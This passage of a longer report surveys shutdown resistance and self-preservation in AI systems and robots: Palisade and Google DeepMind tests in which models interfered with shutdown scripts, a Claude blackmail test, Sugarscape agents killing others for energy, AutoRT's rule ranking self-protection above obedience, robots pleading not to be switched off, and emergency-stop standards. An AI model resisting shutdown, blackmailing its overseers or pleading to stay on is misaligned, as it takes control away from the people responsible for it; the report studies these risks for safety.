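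Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran it 1,000 times in each condition. They counted the model as compliant only if it immediately made the request that would shut down the machine.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
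| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| No priority rule, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The first figure looks worse than it is, because the other 93 per cent includes episodes in which the model only tried to save its work or submit its answers early. In the second condition, whenever the model failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned needing to complete the task or at least keep its progress. The researchers then tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in the last three conditions, and neither resisted in 500 runs of each.

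Google DeepMind concludes that the model had two conflicting instructions and no clear indication of which took priority. It describes the danger as accidental harm, intended by neither the user nor the model, and finds little evidence that the model pursues survival for its own sake.

Part of the dispute is over the word "self-preservation". A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model that blocks its shutdown to finish some maths problems is a clear case of instrumental self-preservation, even if unclear instructions made it possible. The reader said that the model does see staying on as useful for its goal, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs this reasoning. One of the researchers replied that the reasoning was limited to one task in particular circumstances and was not evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation. The reader answered that more capable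 models would find the same reasoning useful in more situations.

The test in the last row of the table best distinguishes instrumental from built-in self-preservation. It keeps the original instructions but moves the shutdown to after the task, and all three models then complied every time. The delivery robot likewise has no reason to avoid the switch once its parcel has arrived. A strong built-in preference for staying on should have led to at least some resistance, though Google DeepMind concedes that a weak one might not have.

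Unclear priorities explain less of the behaviour in other models. Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time after Palisade strengthened its instruction to put shutdown first, according to Chin. Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, but it did find in its own test that Palisade's clearer wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's own wording. A robot's owner therefore can't tell how well an instruction such as "always allow shutdown" will work just by reading it.

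An independent replication supports both groups' measurements for one model, o4-mini. The author did this in a week as a project for a technical course run by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety. Using Palisade's code and 100 runs per condition, the author found that o4-mini interfered in about 15 per cent of runs, compared with 23 per cent in Palisade's tests. With Google DeepMind's instructions, the rate fell to zero.

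A robot that never refuses to shut down in a test may still refuse in use. With no refusals in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, and with none in 1,000 it could be about 0.3 per cent. If owners switched off a fleet of 1,000 robots every night, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean about three refusals a night.

### When shutdown is permanent

TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that Palisade found models resisted shutdown more often when it told them they would never run again. Built-in self-preservation could explain this, because a system that values its own operation loses more from a permanent shutdown than from a pause. The models could also have been trying to complete their task, because a model can finish its problems later only if it runs again.

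Google DeepMind's threat to wipe and replace the model did not increase its resistance to shutdown, but that model already had clear instructions to put shutdown first. The threat might increase resistance only in a model that still has conflicting instructions. In a better test, researchers would wait until the model had finished its task, then tell it that it would be shut down permanently, without any instruction about priorities. The task would then give the model no reason to resist, so any resistance would need another explanation. In Google DeepMind's control experiment, the task was finished before the shutdown, but the model was not threatened.

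In an article for The Conversation, summarised by Digi24, the psychologist Peter J. Marshall points out that models that had prevented a shutdown simply went on with the maths problems and took no further steps to keep themselves running. He considers it an open question why some resistance persisted after researchers gave shutdown priority.

The way companies train the models may explain this behaviour. Chin reports that Palisade's researchers suggest training on maths and coding problems rewards a model mainly for reaching the right answer, and so may teach it to get around whatever is in the way. If they are right, the model treats the shutdown script like any other obstacle. Researchers could check this by blocking the task with something that doesn't threaten the model, such as a locked file, and comparing how often it gets around that block and the shutdown script.

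The models may also suspect that the shutdown isn't real. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of episodes without an advance instruction and 89 per cent of those with one. A model that thinks the shutdown is a puzzle may behave differently with a real owner. A model controlling a robot in a real room might have less reason for suspicion, although a big red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN" could also look staged.

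### A failing charger

In *Butter-Bench*, Andon Labs tested language models on household errands by having them control a TurtleBot 4 robot. During early development, the charging dock failed while the battery was running down, and the software kept instructing the model in control, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to dock again.

At first, it sensibly reported a battery level of 19 per cent and recommended that a person check the dock. After more than twenty failures, it was writing pages of mock error messages, a therapy session for a robot with "docking anxiety", and a musical about being unable to charge. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

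Docking was the robot's assigned task as well as its way to recharge, so the episode is not clear evidence of panic about running out of power. A robot with no interest in its own survival would have received the same instruction and failed just as often. The musical may well have come from the repetition. Having the model repeat an equally hopeless task with a full battery could have tested this.

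Andon Labs then deliberately let the battery run low, made the model believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it if the robot sent a picture of an open laptop showing a confidential document about staff the company was letting go. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though Sharrock and colleagues think it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text on the screen but told the user where to find the laptop.

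In the exchanges that Sharrock and colleagues print, neither model mentions the offer to repair the charger. The researchers also report no comparison with a fully charged robot, so their results don't show that the threat to the battery changed what either model did.

Some of the ordinary errands produced behaviour that could look like self-preservation. In one, the user told the robot to deliver butter to a person and then return to charge. Grok 4 sent the robot to the dock six seconds after announcing its arrival, before the person could have confirmed taking the butter. A model that followed the user's instruction too hastily would have done the same. Across all the models, only about 10 per cent of the trials on this errand succeeded.

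The models were not very good at protecting the robot either. They drove it down stairs until the researchers told them that it had wheels. Even after that, one model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while approaching them to take a photograph as a warning.

The system prompt in *Butter-Bench* also instructs the robot, when it has nothing to do, to put itself in the best position to help in future. This instruction deserves its own shutdown test because the work is never finished, so a model that took it literally would always have an instrumental reason to stay on.

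### Agents that must find energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. A language model controls each agent. Moving takes 2 units of energy per step, staying put takes 1, and an agent dies when it has none left. It can gather energy, give some away, use 150 units to produce offspring, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt describes the surroundings and the available actions but sets no survival goal.

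In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another, the researchers told an agent to fetch some treasure, either along a safe path or through a deadly poison zone. They also repeated the two-agent experiment with a prompt that called the situation a game.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked, "game" prompt | Went for the treasure, safe path | Went for the treasure, poison |
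|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Before one attack, an agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models a tendency towards survival.

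The agents in the two-agent experiment had no task, so staying alive served no assigned goal, and their attacks are hard to explain as instrumental self-preservation. But the averages and spreads in the results fit only six trials per condition, so 83 per cent means five attacks in six. GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one under the "game" prompt, but a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the prompt made no difference. The prompt also listed killing as one of a handful of actions, and a model that has learned from stories and games may simply have continued a familiar kind of scene.

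The results suggest that a single survival instinct doesn't explain both experiments, since only GPT-4o stood out in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but entered the poison zone every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually stayed out of the poison.

An agent that refuses to enter the poison may still be trying to complete the task, since a dead agent can't fetch treasure. The agents that did enter made about half as much progress as they did on the safe path, perhaps because they died before delivering the treasure.

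The simulation gives mixed evidence on hoarding. When food was plentiful, most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units of energy, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. This part of the study used only GPT-4o-mini. In a later experiment with two rich patches of food, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept moving. The agents had no assigned job, so neither pattern shows that they would take energy from one that needed it.

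### A written rule of self-protection

Google DeepMind has given real robots an explicit instruction to protect themselves. Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe a system that ran 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months and collected 77,000 attempts at tasks such as picking up objects. One model describes what a robot sees, and a language model then proposes tasks and filters out unsuitable ones. Both steps include a "robot constitution", a list of rules in plain English. Its first three rules adapt Asimov's laws:

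- F1 forbids the robot to injure a human being.
- F2 requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with F1.
- F3 requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with F1 or F2.

Asimov ranked obedience above self-protection, and Ahn and colleagues reversed the order. They explain that their robots needed more protection from people who might ask for dangerous tasks than people needed from the robots. They also dropped Asimov's ban on letting a human come to harm through inaction, because their robots could do only a limited number of things.

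Taken literally, the new order means that if switching a robot off counts as a threat to its existence, F2 requires the robot to resist and F3 excuses it from obeying. The rules don't define existence, so the language model would have to decide whether an ordinary shutdown counts as a threat.

In AutoRT this could do little harm, because the language model only chose which tasks a robot should attempt, and people could stop any robot at once with a physical button. At least one person also had to keep the robots in sight unless the workspace was fenced off. The same three sentences would matter more in a robot like Palisade's dog, whose model could change the shutdown code.

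Ahn and colleagues tested the constitution as a whole in scenes with people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules, 9 of 50 proposed tasks were safe and feasible. With the rules in the proposal step, 35 of 50 were. A filter that also used the rules then left 30 tasks, of which 25 were safe and feasible. The experiment did not test F2 separately or involve an order to shut down. Ahn and colleagues warn that a language model may not follow the rules in its prompt. In an ordinary sample of tasks, the filter rejected only 17 of the 31 it should have.

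F2 may also have added little, because the constitution has separate rules against lifting anything heavier than a book and against handling sharp or electrical objects. These already exclude many requests that could damage a robot, without giving it a general reason to stay switched on.

### Shutdown resistance as a side effect of training

Developers can change these tendencies through training, so results for one model may not hold for its successor. Most of the shutdown tests used models from 2025. In a related test, Claude blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to shut it down. Chin reports that Anthropic has since reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on examples about safety principles and stories of well-behaved AI. Newer Claude models come close to zero on the original test. That test took place in a simulated office email system, so it isn't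 direct evidence about robots. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal I Can't Say That* (2026) also describes a tendency for models to protect other AI systems from deletion.

Training can also make resistance to shutdown more likely without anybody noticing. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for sets of training examples that look ordinary but cause one of eight unwanted behaviours, including resisting shutdown. The search used a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters and produced 6,575 sets, each with about 150 questions and answers. Many of these sets had the same effect on other models.

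Machine-learning researchers had trouble recognising the danger from the examples. When asked to predict which behaviour a set of examples would cause, they were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86 per cent.

Ye and colleagues measured the models' written answers to questions, and a model that writes about resisting shutdown might not resist it when controlling a robot. Still, a company that trains a model on its own warehouse instructions could accidentally teach it to resist shutdown. As with robots that evolve under selection by survival, engineers could not then remove the tendency by deleting a single term.

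## Robots in service: protective functions, stop buttons and the people who use them

Most robots in daily use protect themselves with fixed rules rather than a survival reward or a language model's judgement. When the battery charge or another reading crosses a limit, the robot interrupts its work and carries out a preset response. Such a rule gives the robot no reason to resist its operators, but it can still take control away from them if the designers ranked it above their commands.

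### What triggers a protective function, and who can cancel it

| Machine | Trigger | Response | Can an operator override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Low battery | Returns to its dock | Yes, by pausing it, switching it off or picking it up |
| Camera drone, return flight | A preset charge level, or only just enough charge to get back | Flies to its take-off point | Usually, by cancelling the return |
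| Camera drone, automatic landing | Only enough charge to descend | Lands where it is | Often not, though the pilot can steer |
| Spacecraft | Low power, wrong orientation or a computer fault | Enters safe mode: turns off non-essential equipment, faces its solar panels to the Sun and waits | Yes, by radio |
| Humanoid with exchangeable batteries | Low battery | Swaps in a charged battery | Depends on the manufacturer's software |

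A spacecraft's safe mode shows that self-protection can give people more control. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode in July 2015, ten days before flying past Pluto, because its main computer had become overloaded. It stopped its scientific work and waited for engineers to decide what to do. Controllers can also disable some safe-mode triggers during a manoeuvre that can't be delayed, such as braking into orbit, because a spacecraft that stopped to protect itself then would fly past the planet. People therefore decide in advance that the spacecraft will protect itself for most of a mission lasting years, but put its task first during the hour or so that the manoeuvre takes.

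Humanoid robots that change their own batteries are a recent development. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed its factory robot Walker S2 swapping its battery in about three minutes. A robot that needs a person to recharge it will stop within hours if left alone, but a robot like this can keep running for as long as it finds charged batteries. A successful swap doesn't show how the robot responds if an operator orders it to stop halfway through, or to keep working on a low battery.

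### Low-battery functions in two drone accidents

*DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes how the police lost control of a six-kilogram drone over Poole, on the south coast of England, in November 2020. The drone, made by the Chinese company DJI, had four rotors and two batteries.

| Time after take-off | What happened |
|---|---|
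| 0:24 | One battery lost its connection, and its display froze at 97 per cent. The total charge fell from 97 to 48 per cent, but the pilot's screen didn't show the total. The drop triggered a limit on how far the drone could tilt. |
| 1:11 | The wind reached the manufacturer's limit of 27 mph. The message on the screen only advised caution. |
| 6:37 | The drone was 552 metres away and drifting downwind at 7 mph. |
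| 7:00 | The drone entered its return-to-home mode but made no progress against the wind. |
| 8:28 | The controller lost contact with the drone, now 806 metres away. |
| 10:05 | With the working battery at 23 per cent, the drone began an automatic landing. |
| 11:17 | The motors stopped. The drone had hit the wall of a house and come to rest on a balcony. |

A drone of this type moves forward by tilting, so a limit on its tilt is also a limit on its speed. The normal maximum was 25 degrees, and the flight data suggest a restricted maximum of about 15. In level flight the rotors' forward pull is proportional to the tangent of the tilt angle, and air resistance grows roughly with the square of the speed. With the manual's normal top speed of 35.8 mph, the restricted top speed comes to about

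$$35.8\sqrt{\frac{\tan 15^\circ}{\tan 25^\circ}}\approx 27\ \text{mph}$$

This rough estimate fits the recorded drift. At 6:37 the wind was blowing at 33 mph and the drone was moving backwards at 7 mph, so it was flying at about 26 mph through the air.

The pilot switched to "sport mode", which normally allows a tilt of 30 degrees, but the limit applied there too. The manual didn't mention it, and neither the pilot nor the police force knew about it. DJI told investigators that the limit was for flight safety but couldn't say at what battery charge it took effect. The AAIB recommended adding the limit to the manual.

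The tilt limit was one of several causes. The pilot probably hadn't pushed the battery fully into place, he missed a message telling him to land as soon as possible, and the wind was stronger than forecast. Still, the AAIB calculates that the drone would not have drifted away if it had been able to reach 38 mph, the top speed on DJI's website. CHIRP's *Know your drone* (2022), a bulletin from a British programme for reporting aviation safety problems, reprints much of the investigation alongside an account of an American military accident. It identifies the pilot's understanding of the control logic as their common theme.

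In December 2022 a different protective function took over from a pilot surveying a building site at Garstang, Lancashire. According to the AAIB's *DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise Zoom* (2023), the drone took off with a fully charged battery. During checks at head height, the displayed charge dropped quickly from 95 to 88 per cent, but this was still enough for the planned flight, so the pilot continued. He was flying it at 50 to 60 metres when the controller reported a critically low battery and the drone began to land.

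The pilot could not cancel the landing. This drone gives a first warning at 30 per cent charge and a critical one at 20. It lands ten seconds after the critical warning, or immediately if the charge is below 6 per cent, and the pilot can only steer it away from hazards. On this flight, the 30 per cent warning never appeared. The drone flew erratically, came close to some unfinished houses and stopped responding to the pilot's steering. It hit a worker on the arm, dropped into some cement and fell to the ground. The worker was not injured.

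Afterwards the battery's gauge showed a charge of 50 to 75 per cent. A repair facility found no fault in the battery or the drone that explained the accident, and the flight log showed no loss of power or control. The AAIB could not determine the cause. If the gauge was right, the drone made an emergency landing with its battery at least half full. An option to cancel the landing might have let the pilot reach clear ground, but only while the drone still responded to him.

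Letting pilots cancel an automatic landing could be dangerous in other cases. In July 2018 a DJI drone over a farm in Aberdeenshire detected low voltage and began to land, although its display showed far more charge than the battery held. The AAIB reports that the drone lost power seventeen seconds later and fell from 25 metres. If a pilot had trusted the display and cancelled the landing, the power would still have failed, and the drone might have been over people when it did.

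Not every loss of control on a low battery comes from a protective function. In November 2024, another drone was returning with a low battery when it stopped responding, flew over a football match and entered a spectator stand, without hitting anyone. The AAIB's summary attributes the return to the low battery, but not the loss of control.

None of these drones was acting to keep itself running, and an automatic landing ends the flight. There also appears to be no documented case of a robot in ordinary service learning to avoid being switched off. Few products could learn this, since most have no experience or model of the switch. A robot dog did resist shutdown, but in a test staged by Palisade Research.

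The lack of cases is good evidence about vacuums and camera drones, which people switch off every day. It is much weaker evidence about robots controlled by language models, since few of them have worked unsupervised for long. Accident investigators would also be unlikely to notice a robot that merely spent more time where nobody could reach it.

### Why the emergency stop bypasses the software

An emergency stop should work even if the robot's decision software has crashed, chosen a dangerous action or learned to avoid being switched off. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, uses them as follows.

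| Stop category | What happens | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | A fault, or movement beyond a safety limit |
| 1 | The robot stops under control, then the motors lose power | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The robot stops under control and the motors keep their power | Protective stop, for example when a person enters the work area |

Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it stops moving. The sensor manufacturer wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category* rules out category 2 for shutdowns in dangerous situations. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so the robot could start moving again.

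According to ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, the emergency stop signal reaches the robot through dedicated safety inputs or safety protocols, and the installer can select a category 0 or category 1 stop. The program that plans the robot's work does not influence whether the robot stops. In Palisade's test, by contrast, the red button worked through code that the language model could change.

Separate safety circuits are also easier to test than a learning program. Universal Robots had its safety functions certified to performance level d, which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous use. Nobody can give a comparable figure for an instruction telling a language model to allow shutdown.

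Software may control the braking in a category 1 stop. If the power went off only when that software reported a standstill, a faulty program, or one that interferes with stopping, could delay the shutdown. A separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed interval prevents this.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power makes a robot arm safe because the arm is bolted to the floor and its brakes hold it. A walking humanoid stays upright only by continually adjusting its joints. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can make it fall, and that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

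It doesn't take long. Treat the robot as a stiff pole with its weight concentrated at a height $l$. If it starts at rest with a small lean $\theta_0$, the lean after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$\theta(t)\approx\theta_0\cosh\left(t\sqrt{\frac{g}{l}}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\cosh$ is the hyperbolic cosine, which soon grows almost exponentially. With the weight at 0.9 metres, a lean of 2 degrees becomes 30 degrees in about one second. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, as much as a 7-kilogram weight falling from 8 metres. Real knees would also buckle, so the robot might come down in a different direction from the one a bystander expects.

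The robot could instead crouch or sit down before it loses power, as in a category 1 stop, but its balancing software would have to keep working during the stop. If one learned program both balances the robot and decides what it does, the emergency stop again depends on the program it is supposed to bypass. A small, separately tested controller could take over for the crouch, with a timer that cuts the power even if the robot hasn't finished crouching. The controller would still have to handle stairs, heavy loads and the damaged joint that may have caused the emergency.

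Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid manufacturer Agility Robotics, told an industry conference that humanoids lacked even the basic red button that stops a robot. She also said the industry was in "a major humanoid hype cycle".

### What standards and European law require

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, revised in 2025, requires an emergency stop. ISO 13850 requires that the emergency stop take priority over all other functions and that resetting it not restart the machine. These rules suit an arm in a factory cell much better than a robot that balances. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standard for personal care robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

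The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for legged, wheeled and other industrial robots that actively keep their balance. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so manufacturers may not have a finished text before mid-2028.

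The EU's Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing an older directive. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Machines whose behaviour changes as they learn must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep the machines safe. A supervisor must also be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine from a distance.

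Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that people overseeing an AI system the Act classes as high-risk be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Cutting the power to a humanoid robot on a staircase would be unlikely to meet this requirement, because the robot could fall. Under an amendment of July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Whether Article 14 covers a particular robot depends on its use and on the product laws that apply to it.

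Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laws rarely acknowledge, as this one does, that the person at the button can be the weak point. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather lists emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing robot standards overlook.

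### When people hesitate to press the button

Researchers have tested this influence by asking people to switch off a robot they have just met. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. The robot gave either good or poor suggestions and was either polite or pushy.

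According to the instructions, switching the robot off would permanently erase its memory and personality. After the game, the experimenter told the participant by walkie-talkie to switch it off. In every condition the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial. Forty-nine people took part, and the analysis covers 38.

| Robot's behaviour | Participants | Average time to switch it off |
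|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions, agreeable | 8 | 34.5 seconds |
| Good suggestions, not agreeable | 8 | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor suggestions, agreeable | 11 | 17.7 seconds |
| Poor suggestions, not agreeable | 11 | 11.8 seconds |

All the participants switched the robot off, but they took almost three times as long when it had been both clever and agreeable. Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results because the groups were small. With eight people and such varied times, the true average time for the clever, agreeable robot could be between about 15 and 54 seconds. The robot begged in every condition, so the experiment can't show what effect the begging had.

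A later experiment did test the plea separately. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested 89 people, mostly students, and analysed data from 85. Each spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which was either chatty and personal or strictly businesslike. A voice over loudspeakers then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. To about half of them, the robot replied, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

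Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds if they had heard the objection and 4.7 seconds if they hadn't. The robot's conversational style had no significant effect on whether people switched it off.

People hesitated longest when a businesslike robot suddenly objected, at 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds for the chatty robot. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the objection to work best after a friendly conversation. They suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed of the businesslike robot. Times in the businesslike group varied so widely that a few very slow participants may account for much of the difference.

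Switching the robot off was optional, so the 13 people who left it on were not disobeying anyone, as a warehouse worker would be if they ignored an order to shut down a machine. Some said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, worried about pressing the wrong thing, or pointed out that they had a free choice.

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, came closer to that situation. They told participants beforehand to switch Nao off at the end of the task. When they were about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Of 106 people, 35 (33 per cent) left it on, close to the 30 per cent in the earlier study.

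Őrsi's study is a partial replication at best. Every robot pleaded, so there was no silent robot for comparison, and the 35 seem to include people who told the experimenter they didn't know what to do. Bartneck's participants also received an instruction, and all of them obeyed. The timing may explain part of the difference, since Bartneck's experimenter gave the order at the moment of shutdown and Őrsi's gave it before the task began.

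Őrsi and colleagues also varied the participant's role. People who had supervised the robot were about as likely to leave it on as those who had worked with it as an equal. When supervisors did switch it off, they decided faster. Putting someone in charge may therefore shorten the delay, but the study doesn't show that it prevents people from leaving the robot on.

A robot can affect people without saying anything. *It was Tragic* (2025) compared a robot whose motors all cut out at once with one that slowly folded inward. Most participants saw the sudden stop as the robot dying and the gradual one as it going to sleep. The gentler movement might make people less reluctant to switch a robot off, but it also made them like the robot more and see it as more intelligent and alive. Bartneck's results suggest that these impressions could make people slower to switch it off the next time.

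An off switch works only if somebody presses it, so a robot that can't interfere with the mechanism can still weaken control by influencing the person. Horstmann's objecting robot had the same working button as the silent one, but fewer people tried to press it. People also hesitated for five extra seconds, in which a robot moving at a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second would cover about seven metres. None of these participants faced an emergency, and people may well react faster when they see danger.

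A robot's plea not to be switched off can also make the human's decision less informative. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, pressing the switch is evidence that the robot's action is harmful. If pity stops the human from pressing it, the robot continues the harmful action and interprets the lack of a press as approval.

A robot can plead not to be switched off without having a survival criterion. In these experiments the plea was scripted, and a manufacturer might add one to make a product charming. A robot that learns from its users could also learn to plead if its reward includes a survival bonus. Designers can easily delete a scripted line, but they would have to train or instruct a language model not to plead, then test whether it still does when a person reaches for the button.

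## Designs that limit how much energy and safety a robot seeks

A stop button is the last means of controlling a robot. Designers can act earlier by capping the survival or energy criterion, so that charge or safety above a set level doesn't count. The robot then has less reason to crowd a charger or avoid its owners. The designer has to choose that level and decide what the robot should do when it can't reach it.

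### Penalising too much as well as too little

A set point makes excess a loss. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, argues for set points in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. He proposes giving a machine several targets at once and subtracting points for the squared distance from each:

$$R=-\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-x_i^*)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the current value of quantity $i$, $x_i^*$ is its set point and $w_i$ is its weight. With equal weights of 1, a robot loses 16 points if only its battery is off, by 4 units, but only 4 points if four quantities are each off by 1 unit. The robot therefore attends to whichever quantity is furthest from its set point. Once all of them are close, further effort gains almost no points, and Pihlakas expects the robot to stay idle.

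A battery drains even while the robot is idle. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) criticises the traditional theory for ignoring such drift. A robot that had to hold its charge at exactly 80 per cent would keep returning to the dock. Pihlakas gives the similar example of an agent that spends its time running between food and water. A designer can avoid this by setting a range, say from 30 to 90 per cent, within which the robot receives no penalty for its charge level.

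Pihlakas also argues that such a machine is easier to interrupt, because it has little to gain by protecting targets it has already met. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Its highest possible score is zero, so if being off also counts as zero, the robot can never score higher by staying on. Like the agents with only negative rewards, it would have a reason to switch itself off. If the designer instead keeps scoring the battery level while the robot is off, a battery that starts at its target of 80 per cent and loses 2 points a month will be 24 points below target after a year, which gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off. Pihlakas acknowledges that the details still need work and testing.

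Learning programs may also fail to keep to a set point. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, tested three standard learning algorithms, each in three configurations, on a five-by-five grid with food. Pihlakas trained each configuration 100 times, for about a million steps each time. The table gives average scores for layouts that changed between episodes.

| Agent | Only eating counts | Eating too little or too much loses points |
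|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| Best learning program | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

The best learning program found food as well as the handwritten rules did, but once it lost points for overeating, it did no better than random moves. Even when the layout never changed, the best score rose only to −72.91. The handwritten rules show that an agent could meet the target, so the failure was in the learning. When a robot has only one battery to manage, this is a good reason to write the rule by hand, as makers of robot vacuums do.

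Pihlakas also saw cases where one of the algorithms did notably well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent. An owner who tested ten such robots would see no failures about 60 per cent of the time.

### Language models with a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models a similar job without a map. The model had to keep a number near 100 while random changes moved it up or down. At each step, the model chose how much to add but could not subtract. It earned 1 point per unit added. If the number was more than 10 away from 100, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the deviation. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small and now old models, in ten runs of 100 steps each.

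Both models largely succeeded when they had one number to control, but with two independent numbers they often started well and then failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both numbers near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one that was already too high and finished 227 above the target. In another, it increased its additions by 5 at a time until it was adding 325 units to a number almost 11,000 above its target. It was then earning 325 points for the addition and losing about 110,000 for the excess.

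Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to a runaway optimiser, a system that increases one quantity without limit. They also suggest that the models may have been copying their own earlier answers, which fits the second run better. The model had access to its whole history, and a series that rises by 5 each time is easy to continue. The model may instead have focused on the reward of one point for each unit added, which had no upper limit. Repeating the experiment without that reward would help distinguish these explanations.

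*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, shows that such failures occur but gives no overall rate. The researchers explain that averages hide the failures, which start at different steps and affect different numbers. A robot that kept charging would have to stop when its battery was full, but no physical limit would stop a model from ordering spare battery packs.

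### A robot that keeps checking

A set point limits how much charge the robot tries to hold, but not how hard it tries to confirm that it is at that level. Nick Bostrom made the general objection in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that a machine with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it might keep counting them forever.

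Suppose a robot's battery gauge has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The robot averages $n$ independent readings and adjusts its charge to match. The squared deviation that remains is then, on average,

$$\frac{25}{n}$$

The expected penalty is 25 after one reading and 0.25 after a hundred, but it never reaches zero. If the robot loses no points for taking readings, it always gains by taking another. If it loses 0.01 points per reading, it stops after 50, because the next would reduce the expected penalty by only $25/50-25/51\approx 0.0098$. If it loses 1 point per reading, it stops after five.

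Pihlakas warns that safety checks carry the same danger, because an AI with an excessively strong safety constraint might use up all its resources verifying that it is completely safe. He recommends diminishing returns for the checks as well. In the gauge example, the returns already diminish, but the robot stops checking only when the checks also carry a penalty.

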